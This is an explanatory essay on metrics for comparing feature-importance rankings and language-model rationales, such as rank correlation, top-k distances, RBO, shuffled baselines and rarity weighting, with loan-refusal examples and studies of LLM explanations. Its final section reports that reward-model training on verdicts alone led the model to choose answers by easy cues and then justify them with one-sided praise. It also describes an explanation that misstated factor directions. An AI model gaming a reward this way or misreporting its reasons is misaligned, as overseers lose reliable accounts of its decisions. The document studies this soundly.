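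| Metric | Formula | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | shared features ÷ k | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Sign agreement | shared features with the same direction ÷ k | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | shared features in the same position ÷ k | 0/3 = 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | shared features with the same position and direction ÷ k | 0/3 = 0 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1)), where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks | 1 − 12/6 = −1 |
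| Pairwise rank agreement | pairs of features in the same order ÷ m(m − 1)/2 | 0/1 = 0 |

Both rationales cite the debt-to-income ratio and missed payments as reasons to refuse, so sign agreement equals feature agreement. The two factors swap places between the rationales, so every metric that involves order gives its lowest possible value.

Rank agreement depends on exact position. Suppose another run cited the loan size first and then gave A's first two factors in A's order. Every shared factor would move down one place, so rank agreement with A would be 0, even though both rationales rank the shared factors in the same order. Pairwise rank agreement would be 1. When there are no ties, pairwise rank agreement contains the same information as Kendall's tau, a common rank correlation equal to the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

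### How much attribution methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues then applied the metrics to LIME, a version of SHAP, and four methods based on gradients, which measure how fast a model's output changes with each input. One dataset was COMPAS, which describes 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features. For a neural network trained on this data, the methods scored somewhat higher on feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than on the other metrics.

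Random rankings would produce the same pattern. The researchers used k = 5, so the chance level of feature agreement is 5/7, or 0.71. The expected pairwise rank agreement between random orders is 0.5. Two random rankings put the same feature in a given position one time in seven, so their expected rank agreement is only 0.14, and their expected Spearman correlation is 0. The higher scores on the first two metrics are therefore not evidence that the methods agree better about which features matter than about their order.

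Other results are harder to attribute to chance. Rank agreement fell as k increased, although its chance level is 1/n for n features at every k. The methods therefore agreed more about the first few positions than about later ones. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for some defendants, so one method partly reversed the other's ranking. Agreement was lower on German credit data, as one would expect, because its 20 features can be ordered in more ways.

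On news sentences, where each word is a feature, rank agreement and signed rank agreement were under 0.1 for most pairs of methods. With k set to 11, about a quarter of the words in the average sentence, random rankings would have a rank agreement of about 0.02 and a feature agreement of 0.25. A rank agreement just under 0.1 is therefore low but several times the chance level. The highest feature agreement that Krishna and colleagues mention for text is 0.61, between two closely related gradient methods.

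For images, LIME and SHAP, which scored large regions of each picture, had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90. Two gradient methods that scored individual pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that feature size could explain the difference. It probably explains some of the difference, since neighbouring pixels are nearly interchangeable and their order means little. But the two pairs also used different methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feature size.

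### What does not carry over to rationales

An attribution covers every feature, so a researcher can choose any k, but rationale A cites only three factors. With k = 4, an exact copy of A would have a feature agreement with A of 0.75, because the formula still divides by four. The value of k therefore can't exceed the length of the shorter list. Here the limit is three, which removes steady income from B. Steady income is the only factor in the applicant's favour, so without it there is little reason to record direction.

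It is also ambiguous when a rationale omits a factor. In an attribution, a low score for loan size means that the method measured its contribution as small. Rationale A may omit loan size because the model gave it no weight or because the model stopped after three reasons.

A rationale may not mention factors in order of importance. Rationale B introduces its first factor with "The main worry", which explicitly ranks it first. Rationale A has no such phrase, so its order might reflect importance or might follow the order of the fields on the application form. One way to check is to shuffle the fields and see whether the factors in the rationale move with them.

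A prompt that asks for a ranked list has to say what the ranking is based on. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, asked ChatGPT for the most significant words in a film review, sorted from most positive to least positive. The order of such a list shows how positive the words are, not how important, so the researchers rightly treated the lists as unordered. A prompt for loan decisions should ask explicitly for the most important factor first. Even then, the stated order may not match how much each factor influenced the decision.

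For rationales written without such a prompt, an extractor could record only the order that the text makes explicit. In B, missed payments would come first and the other two reasons for refusal would tie for second. This loses some information but avoids treating sentence order as a ranking.

### Working out the direction

An attribution has a plus or minus sign, but the extractor has to work out the direction of a cited factor from the prose. This is easy when the rationale states the direction, as in "Steady earnings count in the applicant's favour". For "the sum requested is large for someone in that position", the extractor has to infer that a large loan counts against the applicant.

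A comparison of direction also needs a rule for what direction is relative to. Suppose a third model approves the loan and mentions missed payments as a drawback. Missed payments have the same direction in this rationale as in A relative to the applicant, but the opposite direction relative to the decision, because they support A's refusal and count against the approval. Krishna and colleagues could measure direction relative to the prediction because the explanations they compared always described the same prediction. For models that may decide differently, direction relative to the applicant is better because it shows whether they interpret the fact in the same way.

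Fixing each factor's direction in the catalogue, for example by always treating income as favourable, would be simpler, but it can fail because a factor's direction can vary between applications. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, a credit-scoring study, calculated how often each feature's SHAP value had its most common sign across 100 applications. The figure was 79% for the size of the loan relative to income, but only 53% for income itself. Some of this variation is legitimate, because a program can count the same income in favour of a small loan and against a large one. A catalogue can still fix the direction if the entry includes it, as in "income too low for this loan".

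In the same study, a small language model, phi-2, received signed attributions for an application with a 94% predicted chance of default and wrote a short explanation. The explanation correctly gave home ownership status as a reason for the high risk. It also said that the applicant's age, income and plan to fund a venture raised the risk, although the attributions showed all three lowering it. It omitted the loan amount, which had by far the largest effect. Counting factors without checking their direction would give the explanation credit for the three it reversed. This was a single case with an old model, so it does not show how common such reversals are.

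The study attributes the reversals to the model's prior beliefs, for example that venture loans are speculative and young borrowers are risky. But it also lists the belief that a high income is good, which would have led the model to the right direction for income, so prior beliefs explain at most two of the three errors.

High sign agreement can also be misleading, because most factors in a refusal count against the applicant. In rationales A and B, six of the seven entries do. Two entries with directions assigned at random in that proportion would agree 76% of the time, since (6/7)² + (1/7)² = 0.76. It also helps to report how many shared factors had opposite directions and to read those rationales individually.

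### Too few shared factors

Correlations need more factors than most rationales have. With two shared factors, Spearman's coefficient can only be 1 or −1. With three, there are six possible orders but only four possible values:

| Order in the second list, if the first is 1, 2, 3 | Spearman | Probability if the order is random |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 2, 1, 3 or 1, 3, 2 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
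| 2, 3, 1 or 3, 1, 2 | −0.5 | 1/3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | −1 | 1/6 |

A perfect correlation therefore occurs by chance one time in six, and a random order would produce the −1 for A and B half the time. An average over several hundred pairs of rationales can be informative, but the value for one pair means little.

Averaging Spearman's coefficient also creates a selection problem. The coefficient is undefined for pairs of rationales that share fewer than two factors, so the average leaves out the pairs that disagree most. For the remaining pairs, the calculation ignores any factor that only one rationale cites. If one rationale's most important factor is missing from the other, the two seriously disagree about importance, but this has no effect on the correlation.

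### Lists with different members

Comparing search engines raises the same problem, because two engines rarely return the same ten pages. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003) developed distances for such lists in *Comparing Top k Lists*. They pointed out that set overlap would treat two top-ten lists as very close even if one were the reverse of the other. Rank correlations don't work either, because they require both lists to contain the same items.

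Their version of Kendall's measure goes through every pair of items that appear in either list and adds a penalty when the lists imply opposite orders. It assumes that an item missing from a list ranks below everything on it. There are four cases:

- If both lists contain both items, the penalty is 1 when the orders differ and 0 otherwise.
- If one list contains both items and the other contains only one, the second list implies that its item ranks higher. The penalty is 1 if the first list has the opposite order.
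- If each list contains a different one of the two items, the lists imply opposite orders and the penalty is 1.
- If one list contains both items and the other contains neither, the second list implies nothing about their order. The researcher chooses a penalty between 0 and 1, and the neutral choice is ½.

The top-three lists of A and B contain four different factors, which form six pairs. The debt-to-income ratio and missed payments appear in both lists but in opposite orders, which adds a penalty of 1. The short time in the job appears only in A and the loan size only in B, which adds another 1. The other four pairs each combine a shared factor with an unshared one that ranks third in its list, so they add no penalty. The distance is therefore 2. Under the neutral choice, two lists of three with nothing in common would have a distance of 12, so A and B are fairly close.

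Fagin and colleagues define the distance for lists of equal length, but the rules also work on the full version of B. Steady income then adds a penalty of 1 when paired with the short time in the job and ½ when paired with the loan size, since A contains neither steady income nor the loan size. The distance rises to 3.5.

Their second approach, based on Spearman's footrule, puts any item missing from a list in position k + 1 and adds up the differences in position between the two lists. For A and B, each of the four factors moves by one place, so the distance is 4 out of a maximum of 12.

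Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, wanted a measure that could handle different members but would also give more weight to the top of the list. Their rank-biased overlap (RBO) compares the lists at every depth. If A₁ is the share of the first entry that the lists have in common, A₂ the share of the first two, and so on, then

RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

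The parameter p can be read as the probability that a reader who has looked at one entry goes on to the next. The reader looks at two entries on average when p = 0.5, and ten when p = 0.9. For lists that end, one option is to assume that agreement stays at its last level. A and B have the same first two factors in opposite order, so A₁ is 0 and A₂ is 1. A₃ is 0.67. With p = 0.5 and this assumption, RBO is 0.42.

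These measures give different results when rationale D is included, which lists missed payments, loan size and short time in the job, in that order.

| Measure | A and B | A and D | B and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Spearman on shared factors | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top-k Kendall distance | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Top-k footrule distance | 4 | 6 | 4 |
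| RBO, p = 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.79 |

Spearman's coefficient is 1 for A and D (perfect agreement) and −1 for A and B (exactly opposite order). By the last three measures, A is closer to B than to D, because D leaves out the debt-to-income ratio, which A cites first. An applicant would probably also consider A closer to B, since both name the same two main problems and someone who read only D would not learn about the debt-to-income ratio.

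Of these measures, only RBO clearly separates all three pairs, because it scores B and D higher for sharing a first factor, but the separation depends on p. With p = 0.9, the three values lie between 0.585 and 0.685, because most of the weight falls on positions beyond the third, where the lists have no entries. A low p therefore suits short rationales better.

These measures have two drawbacks for rationales. First, they treat missing items as ranked lowest. This is correct for search results, where the engine ranked everything and showed the top ten, but a model may omit a factor for other reasons, such as having already given three. Second, the top-k Kendall distance can violate the triangle inequality, which requires that the distance between two lists be no greater than the sum of their distances to any third list. Fagin and colleagues give an example with three lists of two items, in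 which the distance is 1 between the first and second lists and 2 between the second and third, but at least 4 between the first and third. Such violations can cause problems for programs that cluster many rationales. The footrule version that puts missing items in position k + 1 satisfies the inequality.

Fagin and colleagues also show why it helps to look at membership and order separately. They compared the top 50 results of seven search engines on 750 queries and found that two competitors, AOL and MSN, returned very similar lists. Both got some of their pages from the same supplier, Inktomi. HotBot also used Inktomi's pages, but its lists were only moderately similar to the other two, which suggested that it ranked the pages differently.

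### Tied scores from ChatGPT

An early application to language models was a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues. They had ChatGPT classify 100 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and give every word an importance score between −1 and 1. They compared these scores with those from LIME and from occlusion, which removes one word at a time and records how much the model's stated confidence changes. Every pair of explanations disagreed strongly on Krishna and colleagues' metrics. No method consistently did best on tests of faithfulness, so there was no obvious reason to prefer one explanation over the others.

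Many of the scores were tied, which makes the disagreement hard to interpret. The sentences averaged 18.2 words, but ChatGPT used only 2.72 different scores per sentence when it explained before classifying and 5.69 when it explained afterward. For one sentence, it gave "entertainment" and "education" 0.75, "Offers" and "rare" 0.5, and everything else 0. Occlusion had the same problem because removing a word often left the stated confidence unchanged. Its scores were exactly 0 for 82.6% of words when ChatGPT explained first and 54.5% when it classified first.

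A strict ranking has to break ties, and breaking them at random creates disagreement. Take a sentence of 18 words in which 15 have an occlusion score of 0. Those 15 words form 105 of the 153 possible pairs. If a program ranked this explanation twice, breaking the ties at random each time, only the other 48 pairs would be sure to match. The expected Kendall's tau would be 48/153, or 0.31, which would suggest weak agreement even though the explanation is the same.

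Huang and colleagues tried to get finer scores by showing ChatGPT examples with values such as 0.163. The scores became less round, but few were distinct, and the model tended to reuse the example's number whenever the same word appeared. The model was an early version of ChatGPT, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest. A better solution is to give tied items the same rank and use a version of tau that allows for ties. Rationales also produce ties, because phrases such as "also" and "in addition" often join factors without showing which matters more.

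### Model rankings against a credit program

Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, compared language models' rankings of features with reference rankings for loans from the US company LendingClub. They trained two programs to predict defaults from 24 features: a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The reference rankings came from the weighted features for the logistic regression and from SHAP for XGBoost.

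When a prompt included the reference ranking and asked for a copy, the language models made only one error in 3,000 outputs, a wrong feature name. This shows that the models can follow a formatting instruction, but it is not evidence that they understood the programs.

In the harder task, the models saw an applicant's details and the predicted probability of default, and had to name the four features that had contributed most. The score was Overlap@4, which is feature agreement with k = 4. Its chance level is 4/24, or 0.167. The averages over about 500 loans were:

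| Model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.199 | 0.515 | 0.214 | 0.383 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.064 | 0.415 | 0.233 | 0.321 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.067 | 0.182 | 0.102 | 0.204 |

Without examples, most of the scores were near chance, and Claude and Gemini were well below it on the logistic regression. A score that far below chance means the models consistently chose features the program gave little weight. Geng and colleagues think the models relied on general ideas about credit risk, which is plausible. The feature list may also have contributed, because it included near-duplicates, such as loan grade and loan sub-grade, and naming the wrong one counted as a miss.

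Two worked examples improved the scores considerably for the logistic regression, but some of the gain could come from a model repeating features from the examples. The top four features in one example were annual income, loan sub-grade and the two ends of the applicant's credit-score range. The same four features lead a sample reference ranking that the researchers print in full, so copying the example would have earned a perfect score on that loan.

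Geng and colleagues also asked the models to rank all 24 features. Gemini often ranked only one or two, so they analysed only GPT-4-turbo and Claude. They calculated Kendall's tau on the features that appeared in the top K of both rankings. For the logistic regression with two examples, tau at K = 20 was 0.399 for GPT-4-turbo and 0.358 for Claude. Without examples, it was 0.126 and 0.159.

The results at K = 5 show the small-list problem. Without examples, Claude's overlap with the logistic regression was 0.210, or about one shared feature per loan. Tau requires at least two, so it must have been undefined for many loans, although the reported sample for this setting is 500. Adding examples raised the overlap to 0.536 but lowered tau from −0.108 to −0.144. Claude matched more of the regression's features but still ordered them slightly worse than chance. With only two or three shared features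 per loan, however, the order is very noisy.

The language models were also guessing how another program had used the data rather than explaining their own decisions, so a poor guess doesn't show that they would misreport their own reasons. All three models are also much weaker than the best current ones.

### Same features, different order

The credit study with the reversed explanation, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, is also an example of high overlap with weak agreement about order. It ranked the features of a single credit-scoring system by SHAP and by LIME, averaged over sets of applications. The two top-ten lists shared eight features, though two random lists drawn from the system's 17 features would already share about six. On the eight shared features, Kendall's tau was 0.43, which means that 20 of the 28 pairs were in the same order and eight were reversed.

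The p-value was 0.18, so random orders would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, 18% of the time. The test did not show that the orders are related, but this is not evidence that they are unrelated. With only eight items, tau must be about 0.64 or higher for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

The correlation also leaves out the largest disagreement. LIME's top feature was whether the applicant owned a home outright, but SHAP ranked it eleventh, so it wasn't among the eight features shared by the two top-ten lists. The two top-three lists shared only one feature. A top-k distance or RBO would have included home ownership, and RBO would have given it the most weight. Some of the difference may come from the samples, because the SHAP ranking used 100 applications and the LIME ranking used 50.

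For comparison, the study also used SHAP to rank the features of the system's five component programs. The programs' top-ten lists had an average overlap of 0.86 and an average tau of 0.78. Changing the explanation method therefore affected the order more than changing the program did. The system nevertheless averaged the SHAP and LIME scores and passed the top four features to the language model. The study argues that when two methods agree on the set of features but not the order, combining the sets and weighting each feature equally is more defensible.

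Splitting the input into smaller parts can also make explanations appear more consistent. Aswani and Shetty (2024), in *Explainable News Summarization*, applied several of Krishna and colleagues' metrics to programs that summarize news articles. They report that explanation methods disagreed much less when each segment of an article was summarized and explained separately. A segment has fewer sentences than the whole article, so for a fixed k, more feature agreement is expected by chance. The improvement is hard to judge without correcting for this.

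### Is rank correlation a good test?

Researchers have also used rank correlation to decide whether an explanation is valid. Some language-processing programs have attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to the program's representation of the text. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued in 2019 that these weights don't explain a prediction, partly because they correlate poorly with the scores from attribution methods. Later papers presented higher correlations as evidence that their versions of attention explained predictions better.

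Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, argue against rejecting an explanation method because its rankings correlate weakly with another method's. Their first argument is that the attribution methods used for comparison don't agree with each other either. They compared five of these methods and an attention-based one on five datasets. For DistilBERT, a small language model, Kendall's tau between two versions of SHAP was only 0.04 to 0.18. If two approximations of the same quantity correlate that weakly, a low correlation with either one is no reason to reject a third method.

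They also argue that similar explanations can have weakly correlated rankings. For the sentence "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", most of the methods highlighted roughly the same words, but the average tau was 0.01. Tau gives the order of unimportant words such as "an" and "the" as much weight as the order of important ones.

That effect is real, but it probably doesn't explain a value as low as 0.01. The sentence has about 15 tokens, including punctuation and two markers that the program adds. If two methods agreed on which three tokens were most important but otherwise ordered the tokens at random, 36 of the 105 pairs would necessarily match, and the expected tau would be 0.34. The methods must therefore have disagreed about the important words more than the highlighting suggests.

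The third argument is that there may be no single ideal ranking. When two words in a pair of sentences contradict each other, for example, it is unclear which is more important. Several rankings could then be reasonable, and a method that produced one would look bad if judged against another. Similarly, if a loan applicant has both high debts and missed payments, an experienced loan officer might put either problem first.

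These arguments work against using rank correlation to judge whether an explanation is right, but they are much weaker against using it to describe how far two explanations differ. Neely and colleagues accept that it shows whether two rankings are similar. The low tau between the two versions of SHAP is useful to someone choosing between them because it shows that they rank words very differently. If A and B order their factors differently, the applicant's idea of what to fix first would depend on which run produced the letter, though the difference doesn't show that either rationale is mistaken.

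## Whether the score rewards generic factors

Two rationales can share factors because they describe the same application, or because the models cite those factors for almost every applicant. A factor that models cite for most cases of a kind is generic, and it gives little information about any one applicant. Of the measures for factor lists discussed so far, only Krippendorff's alpha accounts for generic factors, because it compares rationales for the same case with rationales for different cases.

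### Stock factors

Suppose a lender's model has five stock factors and cites each of them in 90% of its refusals, whatever the application contains. Two rationales for different applicants both cite a given factor with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, so they share 4.05 factors on average. At least one of them cites it with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.99, so the two lists together contain 4.95 distinct factors on average. The Jaccard index is about 4.05/4.95, or 0.82, which is about twice the 0.40 for rationales A and B, even though A and B explain the same refusal.

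In general, let pᵢ be the citation rate of factor i, meaning the share of cases in which it appears. Rationales for two unrelated cases then share, on average,

p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

factors. For two models with different habits, each term becomes the product of the two models' rates. The factors don't have to be independent of one another for this to hold. Missed payments and high debts can appear together as often as they like, as long as the two cases have nothing to do with each other.

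Correcting for list length removes only part of this overlap. For lists of k factors from a catalogue of n, the correction subtracts k²/n, which assumes that all factors are equally likely to appear. The sum of squared citation rates equals k²/n plus n times the variance of the rates, so k²/n is its minimum. The correction therefore leaves in more generic agreement when a model's citation rates vary more across factors.

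In the example, suppose the catalogue has 20 factors and the model never cites the other 15. The average list has 4.5 factors, so under the length correction, two unrelated rationales should share 4.5²/20, or 1.01, factors on average, but they share 4.05. Over many rationales, the measure Φ from Nogueira and colleagues would be 0.87. Their rule of thumb classes that as excellent agreement, even though the rationales are for different people and do not depend on the applications.

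Replacing k²/n with the sum of squared rates fixes the problem:

(shared factors − Σpᵢ²) / (average list length − Σpᵢ²)

The result for the stock-factor model is (4.05 − 4.05)/(4.5 − 4.05), or 0. But the denominator is only 0.45, so less than half a factor separates no real agreement from perfect agreement. A single pair of rationales can't show such a small difference, and even an average needs many pairs. Estimating the rates also requires rationales for many applications, so someone who has only A and B can't use the correction.

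### Pairing rationales with the wrong case

A simpler method is to measure how much each rationale overlaps with one for a different case. This shuffled baseline needs no catalogue and no estimates of citation rates. It also captures some measurement errors. For example, if the extractor adds "overall creditworthiness" to every list, both the shuffled overlap and the real overlap rise.

In the best-known example, Liang and colleagues compared GPT-4's comments on research papers with those of human reviewers. They used 3,096 papers from 15 journals in the Nature family and 1,709 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. GPT-4 received up to 6,500 tokens of each paper and wrote structured feedback, including reasons to accept or reject the paper and suggestions for improvement.

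To compare reviews, GPT-4 first extracted a list of the criticisms in each one, leaving out praise. It then received two lists, paired the points that matched, and rated the similarity of each pair from 5 to 10. The researchers found the matching too lenient, so they kept only pairs rated 7 or higher. Three of them then judged 12,035 pairs of comments without seeing GPT-4's matches. The matching had a precision of 0.777, a recall of 0.878 and an F1 of 0.824 against their judgments. On a subset of 800 pairs, these three agreed with one another 89.8% of the time.

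These figures suggest that the reported overlaps are slightly too high. The program found 882 matches in the sample, and the annotators found 780. If the same ratio holds for the whole dataset, the 30.85% overlap between GPT-4 and a human reviewer should be about 27%. The 28.58% overlap between two human reviewers should probably be reduced by a similar proportion, so the conclusion that GPT-4 overlaps with a reviewer about as much as another reviewer does would still hold.

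For the baseline, Liang and colleagues paired GPT-4's feedback with human reviews of a different paper. For the Nature family, the other paper came from the same journal and the same broad category, such as biological sciences. For ICLR, it came from the same year. The table shows the share of GPT-4's comments that matched:

| Comparison | Same paper | Different paper |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, Nature family | 30.85% | 0.43% |
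| At least one reviewer, Nature family | 57.55% | 1.13% |
| One reviewer, ICLR | 39.23% | 3.91% |

Almost none of the overlap remained after the shuffling, so the comments that GPT-4 shared with reviewers were specific to the paper. But the test doesn't measure how generic the rest were, and on Nature papers 69% of GPT-4's comments matched no reviewer's. A remark that GPT-4 made on every paper and reviewers never made would have matched nothing before or after the shuffling. Some evidence suggests that GPT-4 does repeat itself. On ICLR papers, it commented on the implications of the research about seven times as often as the human reviewers did, and some researchers who tried the system on their own papers complained that its points were vague. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) cites a later system that reduced the rate of generic comments to 29%, from 60% for GPT-4. A rate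 of 60% is compatible with a shuffled overlap of 0.43% if reviewers rarely make the same generic comments. Comparing GPT-4's comments on one paper with its comments on another would show how repetitive it is.

The baseline also depends on how strictly the program matches. A request for more datasets is the same kind of criticism whether the paper is about translation or proteins, but a strict matcher could reject the pair because the topics differ. ICLR papers are all about machine learning, which may be why their shuffled overlap was nine times higher.

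The fall would be much smaller for decisions based on a few fixed fields. Every loan application has the same fields, and a cited factor is usually the name of a field rather than a remark about a unique piece of work. Suppose the lender refuses another applicant solely because of the debt-to-income ratio and missed payments. That rationale has a Jaccard index of 2/3, or 0.67, with rationale A, which is higher than the index between A and B. For the model with five stock factors, shuffling would leave the average at 0.82.

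A small fall doesn't prove that the rationales are boilerplate, though. Many people who can't get a loan have the same few problems, and the rationales for two applicants with heavy debts should both cite those debts. The shuffle measures how much agreement to expect without looking at the individual application, and in lending that agreement may be high even if every rationale is accurate.

The choice of partner matters for the same reason. A study should pair refusals with refusals, because pairing them with approvals would lower the baseline and make the agreement look more specific than it is. A stricter version pairs applicants with similar debts and payment histories. This tests whether the rationales respond to anything else in the application, but it also subtracts more of the agreement that the applicants' circumstances justify. A study should therefore report how it chose the partners.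 Comparing each rationale with many others gives a steadier figure than comparing it with one drawn at random.

*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) approaches the same problem differently, scoring a review by its mutual information with another review of the same paper. This is roughly how much easier the second review is for a language model to predict when it is given the first. One version also gives the model a synopsis of the task. The score then excludes anything the model could predict from the synopsis alone, so two reviews don't score well merely for describing the same paper. For loans, the application form could serve as the synopsis. Rationale A would then earn credit only for making rationale B easier to predict than it was from the form alone.

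### Identifying the case from the comment

Another test is whether a rationale contains enough information to identify its case. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) applies such a test to short comments. Five chatbot configurations (Mistral, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings) judged 40 actions of recent US presidents and 15 hypothetical reforms twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. Each judgment included a score and a comment of at most 100 characters giving the reason.

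To compare two chatbots on a presidential action, Vasilyev took the first chatbot's 30 comments on that action from one set of runs. A program then ranked all 1,200 of the second chatbot's comments on the 40 actions by their similarity to those 30. If the comments are specific to the action, the second chatbot's 30 comments on the same action should rank highest. The score is mean average precision, which is 1 when those comments always fill the first 30 places. A random ranking would score about 0.025 for the actions and 0.067 for the reforms.

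When the two sets of comments came from different runs of the same chatbot, the average was between 0.92 and 0.95, depending on the similarity measure. When they came from different chatbots, it was 0.80 to 0.84 for the actions and 0.74 to 0.80 for the reforms. All of these averages are far above chance, so the comments were not interchangeable.

However, they may have been distinctive because of their topics rather than their reasons. Almost any comment on the reshaping of the federal judiciary will mention judges or courts, so a comment praising it and a comment condemning it could both count as successful retrievals. This action was one of the most divisive, with scores from −5 to +5. Vasilyev acknowledges that topic words explain part of the result.

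Across chatbots, word overlap identified the reforms about as well as it identified the actions, at 0.80, but embeddings did worse, at 0.74 to 0.77. Vasilyev suggests that the chatbots argued for different reforms in the same terms, such as growth, institutions and long-run costs. This would make the reforms harder to distinguish with embeddings, while word overlap could still use each reform's own vocabulary. If so, many of the reasons were fairly generic, and identifying the reforms depended heavily on topic words.

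Running the test on extracted factors instead of whole comments would remove most of the topic words. It would also suit loan applications, which have no topic that could identify them. The five stock factors would identify an applicant no better than chance. Rationale A would probably do better, because few applicants have high debts, missed payments and a job they started four months ago.

### Weighting factors by rarity

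A researcher can also keep the Jaccard index but give rare factors more weight. The usual weight is the negative logarithm of a factor's citation rate, so a factor cited in every case gets a weight of 0. Search engines have long used the same method to give rare words more influence.

Suppose two rationales share two factors, one cited in 90% of cases and the other in 80%. One of the rationales also cites a factor found in only 2% of cases, such as a recent bankruptcy.

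| Factor | Citation rate | Weight | In both lists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 90% | 0.11 | yes |
| Missed payments | 80% | 0.22 | yes |
| Recent bankruptcy | 2% | 3.91 | no |

The plain Jaccard index is 2/3, or 0.67, which suggests substantial agreement. The weighted index divides the total weight of the shared factors by the total weight of all the factors cited, which gives 0.33/4.24, or 0.08. (The base of the logarithm cancels.) The weighted index is much lower because the rationales agree only on what the lender tells nearly everyone and differ on the one unusual fact.

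The weights make the score more sensitive to errors. A factor that appears once in 1,000 rationales has a weight of 6.9, about 66 times that of a factor that appears in 90% of them. Some of these rare factors will be extraction errors or common factors whose wording the matching step failed to recognize. If "monthly obligations nearly half of income" had not been matched to the debt-to-income ratio, it would have looked very rare and could have dominated the comparison. Setting a maximum weight and checking the rarest factors by hand both reduce the effect of such errors.

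A more basic objection is that a common factor may be the true reason. Rarity measures how much a factor distinguishes this applicant from others, not how much it mattered to the decision. Suppose the lender refuses everyone whose debt-to-income ratio is above 45%, and this rule accounts for 90% of refusals. Two models that both cite the ratio have correctly identified the reason, but the weighted index gives their agreement almost no weight. If one of them also mentions the applicant's unusual job, the score is close to 0.

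Both scores are therefore worth reporting. The plain index measures how far two letters would give the applicant the same reasons, and the weighted index measures how far that agreement goes beyond what most applicants are told. If the plain index is high and the weighted index is low, the models agree mainly on common factors, and a researcher can then check whether citing those factors depends on the facts of each application. A model that cites missed payments for 90% of applicants who have them and 2% of those who don't is responding to the application, however common the factor is, while a model that cites them for 90% of both groups is not.

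### Giving no credit for vague reasons

"Generic" can also mean vague. A debt-to-income ratio of 48% is a common but precise reason, while "the application is weak overall" gives the applicant nothing to act on. Citation rates don't distinguish precise reasons from vague ones, and a vague reason can even look rare if it is worded differently in every rationale.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, published by Alibaba's Qwen team and university colleagues in February 2026, directly addresses vagueness. It covers generative reward models, language models that compare two answers, give reasons and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train other models. The study's main measure, Rationale Consistency, is the share of human reasons that the judging model also gives.

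The researchers started from 1,000 comparisons in HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people chose between two answers and explained why. GPT-5 split the explanations into atomic reasons, each making a single point, and removed duplicates and vague remarks such as "overall poor". The researchers kept only comparisons with three to seven reasons, with an average of 4.4. A second set of 207 comparisons covered creative writing.

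The judging model had to list its reasons in order of importance before giving a verdict. In the evaluation, every model listed the same number of reasons, for example five, so none could score well just by listing more. Another language model, Qwen3 Plus, then matched these reasons one-to-one with the human reasons and scored each human reason from 0 to 1 for how fully the judging model had expressed it. A reason that only called an answer illogical, without identifying where, scored 0.

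The best of the 19 models had a Rationale Consistency of only about 0.4. Some models that chose the right answer about equally often had very different scores, with o3-mini almost 50% below o3. Using DeepSeek-R1 instead of Qwen3 Plus to do the matching barely changed the scores (R² = 0.983).

It is hard to judge how poor a score of 0.4 is without knowing how many of one person's reasons a second person would give. Human reviewers of Nature papers matched only 28.58% of each other's comments, though that was a different task with a different measure. The reference lists may also lower the score, because GPT-5 created them under instructions to keep only problems with the answers, so a judging model could lose credit for correctly citing a strength.

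The rule against vagueness also doesn't catch stock factors that are stated precisely. A loan model that cited every applicant's exact debt-to-income ratio would pass every time. Unlike a shuffled baseline, though, the rule can be applied to a single case and doesn't require citation rates.

### What training does to the reasons

The study then trained judging models with different rewards. The simplest reward was 1 for a verdict that matched the human choice and 0 otherwise. A second reward multiplied this by a score for the reasons, so it was 0 unless the model got the verdict right and gave at least one matching reason.

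The score for the reasons was average precision, which depends on their order. Suppose the human list has four reasons and the model matches two of them, with the first and third reasons on its own list. The precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, and dividing the sum by four gives 0.42. If the same matches came fourth and fifth, the score would be (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or 0.16. Adding reasons at the end never lowers the score, however poor they are. The researchers didn't limit the number of reasons during training, so a model could gain by writing long lists.

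Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse, lowering Rationale Consistency from 0.25 to 0.21 on the general comparisons and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing. The combined reward raised it to 0.37 and 0.25, respectively. During training, the two models earned almost the same reward for their verdicts, so that reward did not show that their reasons were diverging.

DeepSeek-R1 also labelled faults in the individual reasons. The largest change was in one-sided praise, which commends one answer without comparing it with the other. It rose from 17.76% of reasons to 61.97% after training on verdicts alone, but was 0.05% with the combined reward. The researchers argue that careful checking takes effort and earned no extra reward, so the model chose a winner using easier cues and then praised it. The near absence of one-sided praise under the combined reward is less surprising, because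 the human lists contained only problems, so pure praise would rarely have matched anything.

They also tried rewarding only the reasons. The model then gave verdicts that were inconsistent with its reasons, because the reward did not depend on the verdict.

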